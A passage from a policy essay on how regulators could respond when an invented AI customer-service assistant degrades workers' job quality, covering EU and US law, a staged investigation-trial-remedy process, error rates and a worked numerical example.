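**The Digital Services Act** comes closest to the monitor's subject. Companies must assess serious negative effects on people's physical and mental well-being, reduce the risks they find, and pay for an independent audit. Approved researchers can request internal data to study those risks. But the strictest duties apply only to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. A chat assistant might qualify through its search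 function. The invented assistant, with fewer than a million users, would be far too small, and a law about online services would be poorly suited to its customer-service workers.

In the United States, bills to create a regulator for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, are still proposals. A regulator that tested models for dangerous abilities before release would learn very little about people's lives. A separate bill, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner in November 2025, would make large employers report layoffs linked to AI. Those reports would cover people who never use the product, but they would miss the harm in the invented case, where the workers still have their jobs but the jobs have got worse.

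The most useful law for these workers may be EU health and safety law, which is not specific to AI. It already requires employers to assess workplace risks and to adapt work to the people who do it, including by reducing monotony. A labour inspector could use the monitor's results as a reason to visit. Neither this law nor the others would clearly allow a regulator to order a randomised trial, so the trial would need the employers' agreement or new legislation.

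### Between ignoring a reading and punishing it

France's government could ignore its indicators because doing so had no consequences. An automatic fine for a bad reading would get more attention, but it would give companies a strong reason to game the indicators, as English hospitals did when managers' jobs depended on meeting targets. It would also punish some companies for bad luck.

A graded response can reduce both problems. A bad reading leads only to an investigation. If the investigation confirms the problem, a trial tests possible solutions, and the regulator orders a remedy based on the results. A company that games the dashboard can avoid or delay an investigation, but a good score is no defence once the trial has shown harm. The regulator should also investigate a few randomly chosen products with good readings, so that companies can't rely on a good score to avoid investigation.

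Suppose each of the three stages has a 5% chance of a false alarm for each of the monitor's 12 results, and the errors are independent.

| Stages a result has to fail | Chance that at least one of 12 harmless results fails them all |
|---|---|
| First reading | 46% |
| First reading and investigation | 3% |
| First reading, investigation and trial | 0.15% |

Real harms can also be screened out. If each of the three stages has the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only 0.8³, or 51%, of real harms lead to a remedy. Raising that chance to 95% at every stage increases the share to 86%, but requires about two-thirds more people in each study. The errors at different stages may not be independent either. If the first survey used a poor comparison group and the investigation uses it again, both will have the same error. A trial avoids this because it creates its own comparison group by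 lot.

Each stage should have a deadline, because a developer could otherwise spend years disputing the first result while still selling the product. The responsible body should have to publish its decision and reasons by that deadline, and if it doesn't, the next stage should begin automatically. In France, members of parliament could do little more than ask where the report was, so unions, parents' groups and other representatives of the people affected should be able to go to court over a missed deadline.

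### The workers' case, step by step

In the invented case, the customer-service workers' job quality falls from 60 to 42, below the floor of 50. That breach is enough to start the graded response, even though the reading for all groups pooled by size is still positive, at +0.038. A response that depended on the pooled reading would not start. The new figures below are also invented.

| Stage | Who leads it | Time allowed | What has to be true to go further |
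|---|---|---|---|
| Publication and reply | Statistical office; developer and employers reply | 1 month | A group is below a floor, or far below its baseline |
| Investigation | Statistical office, with records that the regulator obtains | 3 months | A new sample confirms the drop, and the assistant is a likely cause |
| Trial | Independent institute | 6 months | A change in the product or the work clearly helps |
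| Remedy | Regulator | 6 months to carry it out | The next survey shows too little improvement |

**Investigation.** The statistical office interviews new workers at firms with and without the assistant. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, so the 10-point gap is half a standard deviation. Detecting it takes about 63 people in each group by the survey formula used earlier, or about 125 in each group if they work in teams of 20 whose answers have a correlation of 0.05. The office can finish a survey this small in weeks.

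The gap is 9 points, close to the original 10. A change in the calls staff handle explains much of it. According to call records, staff spent 35% of their time on angry or complicated calls before the assistant, and now they spend 80%. The developer argues that competition between firms caused the rest of the 18-point drop, and the firms without the assistant answer that competitors' AI caused that competition. The investigators can't settle this, but they already know enough to look for a solution.

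In the trial, the assistant passes a third of the simple calls to staff in randomly chosen teams, and nobody in those teams takes more than three difficult calls in a row. The other teams carry on as before. The institute wants to detect an improvement of 5 points, a quarter of a standard deviation. This would take 251 people per group if their scores were independent, but takes about 490 because they work in teams of 20. The whole trial therefore needs about 50 teams, or 1,000 of the 50,000 workers.

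After six months, job quality averages 43 in the unchanged teams and 51 in the teams with the new arrangement. The difference of 8 points has a margin of error of about 3.5, so the new arrangement almost certainly helps. It is less clear that it lifts workers above the floor of 50, because 51 is within the margin of error. With the workers' own weights, the 8 points add 0.05 to their index, which makes up for about two-thirds of the monitor's estimate of the loss due to the assistant (0.077).

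The trial also measures customer waiting times and the cost of the extra staff time. If waiting times doubled, the regulator would have to weigh that against the workers' gain. It couldn't settle the question with the monitor's weights, because customers of these firms aren't one of the monitor's groups.

As a remedy, the regulator orders the developer to build the new way of sharing calls into the product, and orders the employers to use it or show that another arrangement works equally well. It fines companies only for failing to carry out the remedy or for withholding or falsifying data, not for the original score of 42. This limits fines to conduct that investigators can check and gives the companies less reason to hide the next bad reading. If the follow-up survey finds that job quality has risen by less than 4 points, half the gain in the trial, the regulator can restrict new sales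 of the assistant for customer service until the firms fix the problem.

The process takes ten months from the first publication to the end of the trial, and the developer may replace its model several times in that period. The trial therefore tests how the assistant and the staff divide the work, which is likely to matter with any version, rather than how one model behaves.

Ten months is also too long to wait if people are in danger. If the first survey had shown that workers were having breakdowns, the regulator should have been able to limit difficult calls immediately, for up to three months, or longer if the investigation confirmed the harm. This power would sometimes interrupt a harmless product, but the limit would be easy to lift, and workers may not recover easily from a breakdown.
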